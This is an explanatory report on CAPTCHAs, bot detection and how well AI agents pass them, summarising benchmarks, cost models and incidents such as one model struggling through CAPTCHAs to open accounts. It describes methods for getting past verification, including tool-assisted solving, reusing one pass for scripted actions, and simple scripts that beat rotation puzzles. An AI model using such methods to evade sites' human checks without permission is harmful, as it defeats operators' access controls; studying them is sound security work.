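# AI agents and human verification on the web: CAPTCHAs, bot detection, scraping law and misuse

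## What a website checks before it trusts a visitor

Human verification on the web is the practice of checking whether a site's visitor is a person or a program. Its best-known tool is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) dates the practice to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista put distorted text on the page where anyone could submit a web address for indexing. Sites have since added many other checks, some of which visitors never notice. Together, these tools form a site's human-verification layer, which either identifies people or makes automation too costly to be worthwhile.

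All of these checks rest on assumptions about what software cannot do or cannot get cheaply. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to read a page and choose each action, put several of those assumptions in doubt.

### Opening one account

Automated sign-ups are an old problem for free email services. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) described bots that registered for thousands of email accounts every minute.

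A well-behaved program first reads a text file called robots.txt, which lists the paths the site does not want crawlers to visit. The crawler finds the rules under its own name and follows the most specific one that matches the address it wants. The email provider might list its sign-up page, for example. But Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *RFC 9309*, the current standard, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and nothing in the protocol stops a crawler that ignores them. Whether ignoring them breaks a law is a separate question. The file works only if crawlers give their real names and choose to comply. The standard defines crawlers as automated clients, so it is unclear whether an agent clicking through one person's browser counts as a crawler.

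Once a page loads, the server starts counting the visitor's requests. A rate limit caps how many requests one network address, browser or account may make in a given time. In 2010, many web forums blocked an address after five to seven failed CAPTCHA attempts, according to *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010). This works only if an operator has few addresses, so it fails against one who can pose as many users or rent home internet connections.

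While the visitor types, the site uses passive detection, which assesses browser, network and behaviour signals without setting a puzzle. In Google's reCAPTCHA v3, as Rijo describes it, a script on the page obtains a short-lived token, which the email provider's server sends to Google along with a secret key. Google returns a score between 0.0 and 1.0, with values near 1.0 for a probable person, and most sites set their threshold at 0.5. Signals behind such scores include cursor paths, scrolling, typing rhythm, the browser's fingerprint (the mix of settings and features that distinguishes it), the reputation of the network address and any Google cookies. Some newer products monitor the visitor for longer. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes one from the network company Cloudflare that monitors a whole session. Passive detection depends on software moving, typing and presenting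 itself differently from people. It can also fail because of usage limits. If a site on Google's free tier exceeds a million assessments a month, Google returns a fixed score of 0.9 for every visitor, with no visible sign that scoring has stopped.

If the score is doubtful, the website may show the visitor a CAPTCHA, such as a grid of photographs with an instruction to pick the ones with traffic lights. This test works only if people can see and reason about the images better than bots can.

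The last group, account checks, consists of the requirements for opening an account. These can include a CAPTCHA, a working email address, a phone number that receives a code, a payment or an identity document. Apart from the CAPTCHA, these requirements rely on scarcity more than on how clever the visitor is, on the assumption that a person who has one phone number, bank card or passport will not have a thousand. Motoyama and colleagues observed that Google demanded a code by text message only after the visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and crossed some threshold, such as several sign-ups from one address. They reported anecdotal evidence that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, became hard to buy at any price as a result.

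### Three visitors, three questions

Different kinds of visitor may be filling in that form. A scripted bot follows fixed steps, such as loading the page, filling in certain fields and pressing a button. If the site moves the button, the bot stops working until its programmer fixes it. An AI agent run from a data centre can handle a form it hasn't encountered before, because a model reads the page and decides what to do next. But it tends to arrive from a cloud company's network address, in a fresh browser with no history, and a passive detector can detect both. A user-directed agent acts for a particular person, often inside that person's own browser with their cookies, home connection and accounts, which means that much of what the detector examines is genuine.

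Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that what the industry calls human detection is really the detection of patterns in how people use keyboards, screens and browsers, and that those patterns are changing. One of its examples is an enthusiast who automates the booking of concert tickets that go on sale at night. In that case, software produces the clicks on a person's behalf. Cloudflare sells bot detection and is not a neutral party, but it is hard to see how a detector could avoid this problem.

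The word "bot" conflates three questions about a visitor: whether it is human, whether it is one visitor or many, and whether it is welcome.

Von Ahn and colleagues describe an online poll from November 1999 that shows why checking that a visitor is human differs from checking that they are a distinct person. The technology site Slashdot asked readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science, and recorded network addresses to prevent repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon found a way around this and wrote a program that voted thousands of times. Students at MIT wrote their own the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. The paper proposed letting only humans vote. A CAPTCHA would have slowed the students down, but a patient student could still have voted fifty times by hand, because a CAPTCHA does not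 check whether the same person has already voted.

Being human is not enough to make a visitor welcome. Spammers pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, and no site wants the accounts that spammers open this way. Most sites do want visits from search engine crawlers, which are software. Rijo notes that Google requires advertisers to keep their landing pages open to crawlers, so putting a CAPTCHA in front of a landing page breaks Google's rules. Rijo also reports that 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network were automated in the week to 5 June 2026. A site that treated all automated traffic as hostile would drop out of search results. User-directed agents are a harder case, since each is software acting for one customer, and some sites want them while others do not.

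### The 2003 definition and the "win-win" argument

The CAPTCHA has a more exact definition than everyday use suggests. Informally, von Ahn and colleagues meant a program that can generate and grade tests which most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. The formal version has three parts:

- A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β.
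- An AI problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program solves it with success of at least δ within time τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find.
- A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and if anyone could turn a program that passes it with probability above η into a (δ, τ) solution of some hard AI problem.

The last part of the definition borrows a method from cryptography. Nobody can prove that a program will fail a test that people pass because, according to the paper, the human brain is itself a program that passes. A designer can instead base the test on a problem that researchers have been unable to solve, so that a program must solve the problem to beat the test. The definition also assumes that an attacker knows exactly how the test works, apart from the random numbers in each round, and it excludes any test whose security depends on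 secret code or a secret database. By that standard, reCAPTCHA v3 is not a CAPTCHA, because an attacker who knew exactly how Google computes the score could try to get a good one without advancing AI.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" describes a win-win situation that follows from this definition. If nobody breaks a CAPTCHA, websites can use it to tell people from programs, and if somebody does, a useful AI problem has been solved. The paper, published in 2003, describes early progress toward the second outcome as encouraging. Yahoo was guarding its email sign-ups with a distorted-word test designed by the same team, and the researchers Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed it about 80% of the time.

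When a program breaks a CAPTCHA, computer vision advances, but anyone relying on the test loses protection. One response from von Ahn and colleagues (2003) was that a site can switch to a different unsolved problem. A new solver doesn't affect past sign-ups, whereas breaking a cipher exposes old secrets. Switching worked for a while. In *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014), Google announced that AI could now solve the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Google moved to a checkbox backed by risk analysis, with puzzles for doubtful cases, and began testing image labelling as a puzzle. But this approach needs a supply of problems that are easy for people and hard for programs, and von Ahn and colleagues conceded that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually.

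The other reply was to repeat the test. If people pass with probability β and the best program passes with a lower probability η, a site can widen the gap as far as it likes by giving the test several times and requiring enough passes. For example, a program that passes one time in ten passes twice in a row one time in a hundred. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/(β − η)². Repetition works only if β is larger than η.

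### How people did in 2023

By 2023 there was good reason to doubt that it was. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, first inspected 200 popular websites by hand and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. They then recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each solve ten CAPTCHAs of the kinds in use. Half knew that CAPTCHAs were the subject. The other half believed they were taking part in a study of account creation, and met a CAPTCHA at the end of each form. A follow-up on people who give up brought the total to 1,400 participants and 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The researchers set their human results beside the best attacks in earlier literature:

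| CAPTCHA type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose, game | 18–42 | not available | not available | not available |

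The table doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that bots can outperform people across all these types, which press accounts often reduce to "bots beat humans". It has no bot figures for Arkose, and bots and people score about the same on reCAPTCHA images. The 50–84% for distorted text is the rate at which participants agreed with one another, since the researchers had no answer key, and average agreement rises from 65% to 85% if one ignores capital letters. The 71–85% for the checkbox matches the share of participants to whom Google showed only the checkbox, so it may reflect Google's suspicion of participants more than their mistakes. The bot figures come from separate papers on attacks against earlier versions. Still, bots do much better than people on hCaptcha, and repeating the test widens the gap. If rounds are independent, a person who passes 71–81% of the time gets through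 two in a row 50–66% of the time, while the bot does so 96% of the time.

The study also measured the burden on honest visitors. People who thought they were creating accounts took 26.7% longer on average than those who had come to solve CAPTCHAs. In the follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up, though all were being paid, and those in the account-creation setting were 120% more likely to quit. Mechanical Turk workers are not typical web users, but *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of live traffic, reached a similar conclusion. It followed more than 3,600 people through a university's account service for 13 months and recommended that sites abandon reCAPTCHA v2.

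Designers are still looking for new puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI models. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents puzzles that GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 5.9% of the time. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relays an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful models taking so long to settle on an answer to an odd-shape-out test that the test expired. So the first half of the win-win argument, that a CAPTCHA can tell people from machines, still holds for some puzzles, for now.

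### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

The argument also left out a possibility. An attacker can hire people. The website then loses its protection, and AI research gains nothing.

Motoyama and colleagues studied the paid CAPTCHA-solving trade of 2009 and 2010. A spammer's software forwarded the CAPTCHA image to a solving service, a worker typed the answer, and the software entered it on the site. The researchers bought solutions from eight services and signed up as workers on two. Retail prices started at $1 per thousand solutions. The median response time was 14 seconds, and for all but one service, 86–89% of answers were correct. Workers had earned as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, but by 2010 the usual rate was $0.75 and some earned $0.50. The industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day.

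Software could not compete with human labour on cost. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a solver costing $10,000 to write, with 30% accuracy, would need more than 65 million uses before it beat labour at $0.50 per thousand solutions, and sites changed their puzzles long before that. With general-purpose AI models, an attacker no longer has to write a new solver for every new puzzle, but each solution is not automatically cheaper. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a cost of $2.40 per hundred solutions, or $24 per thousand, for Halligan, a solver built on the older model GPT-4o. By Rijo's account, a commercial service that uses human workers as its fallback advertises $1.00 to $2.99 per thousand for reCAPTCHA v2.

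CAPTCHAs never kept out anyone willing to pay a tenth of a cent to have one solved. Motoyama and colleagues did not conclude that they were useless, because even a small cost can make abuse unprofitable. They used an estimate that one spam message earned about $0.00001, a figure they advised readers to treat with caution. At $0.001 per CAPTCHA, a new email account breaks even after 100 messages, so the spammer loses money if the provider closes the account sooner. *Broken Gates* (2026) states the general rule that a CAPTCHA provides security only by making automated access cost more than it yields.

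### What one pass costs

A short formula shows how the pass rate, the share of attempts that get through, enters into that price. Let each attempt cost c, let the pass rate be p, and let each failure cost a further f, for instance because the site blocks the address or the attacker burns a phone number. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/p of them on average for one success, and (1 − p)/p of those are failures. So:

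cost of one pass = c/p + f(1 − p)/p

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs an attacker $0.01 (c) and each failure adds $0.05 (f). A pass rate of 0.6 then gives a cost of $0.05 per pass, and a pass rate of 0.238 gives about $0.20. If a fake account is worth $0.10, the attack is profitable at the first rate and loses money at the second. The attacker breaks even at a pass rate (p) of 0.4.

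The result depends mostly on f, the penalty for failure. Without it, the two costs would be about $0.017 and $0.042, and both attacks would be profitable. A site that cannot build a harder puzzle can still make attacks more expensive by penalizing failures, though this also penalizes people who fail. The formula also treats p as fixed, so it understates the attacker's costs if a run of failures prompts the site to set harder puzzles.

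With hired workers at their 2010 price of $0.001, a pass rate of 0.87 and f still at $0.05, a pass costs less than one cent. The $0.10 account was therefore already worth attacking, and an AI model with a pass rate of 0.238 does not increase the danger from an attacker who is willing to hire workers.

The cost of solving a CAPTCHA with AI depends heavily on the type of puzzle. *COGNITION* (2025) calculated an expected cost per successful solve of under 10 cents for the types that models had broken, and ten to a hundred times more for six hard types. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a client can use a model to pass one challenge and then switch to a cheap script, which spreads the cost of the solve over everything the script does afterwards. If a pass costs $0.20 and covers a thousand actions, that is 0.02 cents per action. The site can respond by checking more often, but legitimate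 visitors then face more checks too.

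## Solving a challenge: what AI models can and cannot pass

An attacker's cost per pass depends on the pass rate, and AI models have scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on published CAPTCHA tests. Much of that range comes from differences between the puzzles, and some comes from test design. Some researchers ask a model only for the answer, while others require it to use a mouse in a browser. Models also change quickly, so a score from 2025 may be a poor guide to what a newer model can do.

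### From screenshot to submission

An AI agent works through a visual puzzle in a loop. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as having no direct access to the puzzle's state. The agent receives a screenshot, infers the puzzle's probable state, and chooses a click, a drag or a keystroke. It then receives a new screenshot and repeats the process until it submits an answer.

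Suppose a puzzle asks the visitor to drag a slider until a piece fills a gap in a picture. The agent has to read the instruction, locate the gap to within a few pixels, drag the handle, check in the next screenshot where the piece stopped, and submit before the challenge expires. Errors compound across steps, so an agent that gets each of five independent steps right 90% of the time passes only 59% of puzzles.

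*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), *COGNITION* (2025) and Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* (2025) recorded where attempts failed. Together they give a rough idea of which steps fail on which types of puzzle.

| Step | Typical failure | Puzzles most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The model misreads a character or confuses two similar pictures | Distorted text, near-identical images |
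| Locate | The model describes the right target but gives the wrong coordinates or tile number | Placing a dot, clicking small targets |
| Act | A drag stops short or overshoots | Sliders, jigsaws |
| Track the state | The agent loses count of its clicks, or treats new images as an error | Icons in a set order, swapped tiles, grids that refill |
| Submit in time | The model is still reasoning when the challenge expires | Any puzzle, especially with slow reasoning models |

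### From trained recognisers to agents

Older solvers mainly automated the first step, recognising the images. A researcher trained an image recogniser on one kind of puzzle, and ordinary code did the clicking. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) reports that Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) came close to a perfect score on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 images. But a recogniser trained on traffic lights and buses can't solve a slider, so a site could still block these solvers by changing the puzzle.

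*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) weakened that defence by presenting Halligan, a solver that uses the general-purpose model GPT-4o and has no training on any particular puzzle. Halligan converts a puzzle into an abstract description, then searches for the best solution, using GPT-4o to compare candidates. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges (60.7%) across 26 types. It took a median of 4.5 seconds to compose a solution and 6.3 seconds to carry it out, which is within the range of human solving times.

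Misunderstood instructions caused only 3.6% of Halligan's 1,023 failures. Poor visual comparisons by GPT-4o caused 47.7%, and bad output from object-detection tools caused another 21.3%. The remaining 27.4% were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count wrong by one.

In May 2025, Luo and colleagues reported lower scores. Their benchmark has 225 puzzles of 20 types, and they ran the models through Browser Use, an open-source framework that lets a model operate a browser. The best agent, using OpenAI's o3, passed 40.0%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 25.0%, while people passed 93.3%.

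o3's 40.0% and Halligan's 60.7% measure different things. Luo and colleagues left out distorted text and plain image classification because simple programs already solve them, and they designed the remaining puzzles to be easy for people and hard for agents. Their scores are also coarse because each agent attempted each puzzle type only once. o3 apparently solved eight of 20 puzzles, and one more success would have raised its score by five percentage points.

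Models also divided these tasks into more steps than people did. For a puzzle that required clicking icons in a given order, a human annotator counted three steps, while o3 counted five, including memorising the order and checking the page after each click. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve results. OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 cost the most of any agent in the test and passed 5.0%.

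### Three agents on reCAPTCHA v2

Most benchmarks use copies or imitations of commercial puzzles, but in November 2025 Roundtable tested three agents on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page, again using Browser Use. Google chose which of three puzzle types to show. A static challenge is a fixed grid of nine pictures. A reload challenge replaces each picture the visitor clicks with a new one. A cross-tile challenge cuts one image into 16 squares, and the object may span several.

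| Model | Whole trials | Static | Reload | Cross-tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 47.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 56.3% | 13.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 22.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

The first column is higher than most of the others because an agent could try several challenges in one trial. Roundtable set a limit of five, which the agents often exceeded. On a site that blocks visitors after one or two failures, pass rates would be closer to those in the later columns. If the researchers split their 75 trials evenly, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 56% differ by only one pass, 15 against 14.

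The agents failed reload puzzles because they mistook new pictures for an error. They would click the right pictures, see others appear in their place and start undoing their work. On cross-tile puzzles, they almost always selected a perfect rectangle of squares, whatever the shape of the object. GPT-5's main problem was running out of time, because it repeatedly selected and deselected the same square, reasoning at length in between.

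Roundtable sells proof-of-human tools, so it benefits if people lose confidence in CAPTCHAs. Even so, the agents in its tests did worse than the specialised attacks that Searles and colleagues collected in 2023, which reached 85% on reCAPTCHA images. In late 2025, these agents were therefore less of a threat to a site than older software built to solve CAPTCHAs.

### Asking only for the answer

The December 2025 study *COGNITION* tested models without a browser. It used 18 of the 20 puzzle types from Open CaptchaWorld, gave each model the image and the instruction, and asked for a short text answer such as a number or a pair of coordinates. This tests whether a model can perceive and locate things in an image, but not whether it can drag them or keep track of a changing page. The seven entries included GPT-5.1 at two reasoning settings.

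On average, the models got 42.3% right with the original instructions and 43.4% with prompts written for each puzzle type. GPT-5 did best, with 59.4% and 60.7%. These averages hide a sharp split. Models averaged more than 40% on 11 types, including recognising animals and matching objects, but less than 20% on six others:

- clicking items in order
- placing a dot
- picking an area
- selecting patches
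- matching a rotation
- adding up dice

The 40% threshold matters because sites usually let a visitor try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³. A model with a 40% pass rate therefore gets through 78% of the time, and one with a 60% pass rate 94%.

The researchers then showed GPT-5 two solved examples of each hard type. Its score rose from 10% to 25% on clicking in order and from 0% to 50% on rotation, but it still could not solve the other four types. Its written reasoning often described the right region of the picture, but its final coordinate was outside that region.

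An average over puzzle types also gives rare puzzles the same weight as common ones. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *MirrorCAPTCHA*. They identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites, sorted them into 18 categories, and simulated random walks along the links between sites to estimate how often a visitor would meet each one. They also trained a small model on synthetic puzzles. In results from July 2026, its weighted pass rate was 9.4% higher than that of the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model.

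### The HLL benchmark of June 2026

HLL, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", is the most detailed of these tests. Song and colleagues put eight models through ten families of puzzles in a simulated browser. The families are:

- typing out distorted text
- aligning a slider
- fitting a jigsaw piece
- choosing the patch missing from a picture
- clicking targets in a photograph in order
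- clicking icons in order
- choosing images by category
- swapping misplaced tiles
- moving pieces on a board to make five in a row
- solving logic or arithmetic problems

The researchers first tested each model on puzzles on clean pages, then added a background web page and decoy buttons. They also made the puzzles harder for five puzzle families, and for eight they checked the record of the agent's actions as well as its answer. A drop in score means little unless both scores cover the same families, so the table includes clean-page averages for the same sets of families. The average for the five families is calculated from the study's scores for each family.

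| Model | Clean, all 10 | Cluttered, all 10 | Clean, same 5 | Harder, 5 | Clean, same 8 | Actions checked, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 97.8% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 47.0% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 32.6% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
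| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than 96% of the time in eight of the ten CAPTCHA families. It did worst at clicking icons in order (55.5%) and the board puzzle (63.0%). Across all eight models, distorted text was easiest, with an average pass rate of 84.8%. Clicking icons in order was hardest at 21.0%, followed by swapped tiles at 25.3%. The weaker models often misread the picture. Those in the middle tended to find the target but click or drag in the wrong place, and the strongest failed mostly on puzzles that require several actions in the right order.

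Clutter lowered Opus's score by about 11 points and left GPT-5.4's average almost unchanged, but GPT-5.4 fell from 61.5% to 26.0% on the board puzzle and rose from 68.5% to 100% on sliders. Decoy buttons should not make a slider easier, so the layout of the cluttered page may have helped, or the difference may be chance. Either way, scores for single challenge families should be interpreted cautiously.

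Every model did worse on harder puzzles. When the researchers shrank the handle in the slider puzzle and tightened the tolerance, Gemini's score fell from 92.3% to zero. When they swapped two pairs of tiles instead of one in the tile puzzle, Opus's score fell from 96.5% to 40.0%. A site could make similar changes, but at some point people would fail too, and these results include no human scores to show where that point is.

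The study gave agents up to 1,200 seconds per puzzle, far longer than people need, but live challenges can expire within a few minutes. HLL therefore provides little evidence of whether agents can complete the last step, submitting in time, which was GPT-5's main problem in Roundtable's test.

### What the action check measures

In the last column of the table, a correct answer is necessary but not sufficient. The page keeps a log of the agent's clicks, drags and moves, and accepts the answer only if the log fits the way a visitor would have solved the puzzle. The rules depend on the family:

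- For sliders and jigsaws, the log must contain a continuous drag over a sufficient distance, without sudden jumps.
- For clicking in order, the clicks must not all land at the same offset from the centres of their targets.
- For choosing images or patches, the agent must not repeat the same wrong selection again and again.
- For tiles and boards, every move must be legal, so that one swap changes only the permitted number of positions.

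Checking how a slider was dragged measures something different from solving ability. A model may work out where the slider belongs and move the handle there in a single jump. The final position is correct, but the log contains no believable drag.

The ranking changes because Opus lost most in families where it had been nearly perfect. It fell from 96.5% to zero on swapped tiles, from 98.3% to 10.0% on sliders, and from 96.5% to 8.8% on clicking photo targets in order. Gemini barely changed on swapped tiles (53.8% to 49.8%) or the board puzzle (88.0% to 90.3%), and those two families account for much of its lead. The check did lower Gemini's score on jigsaws, from 76.5% to 12.5%.

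Song and colleagues state that HLL does not reproduce a full commercial bot detector, which would also examine the browser and the network, so the 23.8% is not Opus's chance of getting through a real website. Without human scores, nobody can tell how many people the check would reject. The check also lacks the security that von Ahn and colleagues wanted in 2003. They assumed that an attacker knows exactly how a test works, and producing a smooth drag is not an unsolved problem in AI. The low scores show that these models did not leave a convincing record by default, but they do not show that software cannot produce one.

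### Hard for a language model, easy for a script

These benchmarks measure what AI models can do, but a website needs to know what any software can do, which can be very different. Fehrensen and Hubler, at Bern University of Applied Sciences, showed this in August 2026 with three kinds of puzzle from darknet sites. In the first, the visitor turns the centre of a picture until it lines up with the ring around it. In the second, the visitor looks through many coloured circles and clicks the only one with a gap. The third is a grid of nine pictures, some of which contain insects.

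For the two geometric puzzles, the researchers wrote classical image-processing scripts that used no AI model. The rotation script finds the angle at which the edge of the inner picture best fits the edge of the ring. The researchers tested each solver on ten examples of each puzzle.

| Solver | Rotation | Open circle | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical script | 100% in 0.006 s | 100% in 1.4 s | not tested |
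| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% in 67.0 s | 100% in 88.1 s | 100% in 49.4 s |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 10% in 65.9 s | 10% in 12.9 s | 90% in 8.5 s |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 10% in 2.5 s | 10% in 1.3 s | 10% in 8.0 s |
| GPT-4o | 10% in 3.3 s | 20% in 1.6 s | 80% in 2.2 s |

On rotation CAPTCHAs, the script was more accurate than Gemini and about 11,000 times faster. The site accepted only eight angles, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o or Grok did. With only ten examples, a solver with a true pass rate of 75% would get all ten right about 6% of the time. This uncertainty does not change the main comparison, because a 75% solver that takes six milliseconds would do the site just as much damage.

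The models' explanations showed that they could usually see the answer. Grok correctly described the open circle as a cyan ring in the lower central area, then gave coordinates too far off to be accepted. In one insect puzzle, it found both insects but numbered the middle-left square 5 instead of 4. With reasoning switched on, its insect score rose from 10% to 90%. When the researchers replaced the rotation task with a choice among eight already rotated images, every model improved, to between 50% and 80%.

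Fehrensen and Hubler then let the models call the scripts as tools. GPT-4o and both versions of Grok submitted the scripts' answers and scored 100% on both geometric puzzles. Gemini scored only 80% on rotation because it sometimes rejected a correct answer. In one case the picture lined up best at about 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45, so the script proposed 135. Gemini rejected this because of the slight misalignment and chose 315 degrees instead. When the researchers supplied the exact angle, Gemini accepted every proposal.

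CAPTCHAs on darknet sites are simpler than those on ordinary sites because visitors often switch off JavaScript, the code that runs inside a web page, to avoid tracking (Pogorelec, 2026, *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*). Without JavaScript, a site cannot observe how the mouse moves or how long a click takes, so it must rely on the puzzle alone to tell humans from bots.

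The Bern results weaken one recommendation in *COGNITION*, which advised sites to prefer puzzles that need an exact position over those with a few fixed choices. That advice assumes an attacker who sends pictures to an off-the-shelf model without other tools. A purely geometric puzzle stops that attacker but may be trivial for someone with a short script. *COGNITION* also suggested combining several difficulties in one puzzle. This is more promising because a script cannot easily interpret an unfamiliar instruction, though a model with the right tools can both interpret the instruction and solve the geometric part.

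Solving photo grids does not require a leading model either. *Robot Visions* (September 2026) used two free models, CLIP and OWLv2, against reCAPTCHA's image challenges without further training. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and can score how well a picture matches a phrase such as "traffic light". The researchers avoided paid models to show that breaking reCAPTCHA does not require them. GPT-5's failure on cross-tile images in a browser is therefore weak evidence of how a purpose-built program would perform.

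### Conflicting reports in September 2026

Anthropic published the transcript of an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 tried to open online accounts. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the transcript runs to 1,022 pages. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read it, estimated that CAPTCHAs took up about 95% of the text.

Mythos 5, the model whose odd-shape-out test expired, had trouble that was only partly visual. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, reports that it failed to recognise that a challenge had opened in a new window, and that it once kept solving CAPTCHAs for half an hour after creating the email address it needed. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that the model read one distorted text correctly and learned to pass the visual tests, but reasoned for more than two minutes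 at a time, so the site rejected its answers as expired. It got through once it worked faster. Dellinger's headline is therefore too strong, because the CAPTCHA delayed Mythos 5 considerably but did not stop it.

The other story was about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lausson (2026) reported in *« I'm Not a Robot »* on 7 September that an OpenAI engineer had announced that the model finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal. The levels include distorted text, drawing a circle, keeping a rhythm and parking a car. According to Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026), the model received the game's "human certificate" at the end. Schneier compared the two stories, noting that none of the reports about Astra was official and that it was hard to know what to believe.

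Both stories can be true, because they involve different models from different companies, and a game is not a working defence. 심 (2026), in *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과*, a report for the South Korean news agency Yonhap, makes this point and concludes that Astra had not defeated real CAPTCHA security as a whole. Mythos 5 faced a live service whose challenges expired. Neither story gives a pass rate, because each describes only one success. Astra finished one game, and the Mythos 5 transcript shows one pass after a long struggle.

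Results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence that the HLL scores are becoming outdated. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When it launched in 2026, every leading model in the test scored below 1%, according to R&D World, a trade publication. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were near zero. HLL included all three. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published later that year, reports 62.7% for Astra in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

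ARC-AGI-3 tests planning and keeping track of a changing state, the skills on which the strongest models lost most of their points on HLL's clean pages. It contains no CAPTCHAs and does not judge how naturally a player moves a mouse, so it does not indicate how Astra would do on HLL's action check. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows how much results depend on the software around a model. Roundtable blamed some of its agents' failures on the loop in Browser Use, which handled changing pages badly, and developers can fix that without waiting for a better model.

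## Passing as human: detection from browser, network and behaviour

Many websites now assess visitors without showing them a puzzle. *Broken Gates* searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites for four common checks and found at least one on 35,786 of them. About two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which relies on a score alone.

Software passes as human when a check of its browser, network or behaviour treats it as a person. This is a separate ability from solving a puzzle. In the HLL benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 could move a slider to the right place, but the page rejected the way it moved. An agent working in somebody's everyday browser may get in without ever being shown a slider. It need not be pretending, since the browser really is its user's.

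### What gives software away

Any web page can read a browser's screen size, fonts, time zone, graphics hardware and many other properties, which together form a fingerprint. Fingerprints used to expose scripted bots because many of them ran in stripped-down browsers that lacked normal features or reported that a program was in control. An agent that controls an ordinary copy of Chrome has the same kind of fingerprint as a person using that browser.

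In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well browser fingerprints distinguish AI agents from one another and from people. They built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum), ran seven agents through it 1,000 times each, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. Using 418 browser features, their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82 at telling the seven agents and the students apart. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Most of the errors arose because three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, since the fingerprint described the computer rather than the software using it. The students used their own machines, so none of them shared a fingerprint with an agent, but an agent installed on a student's laptop might well have had the same fingerprint as the student.

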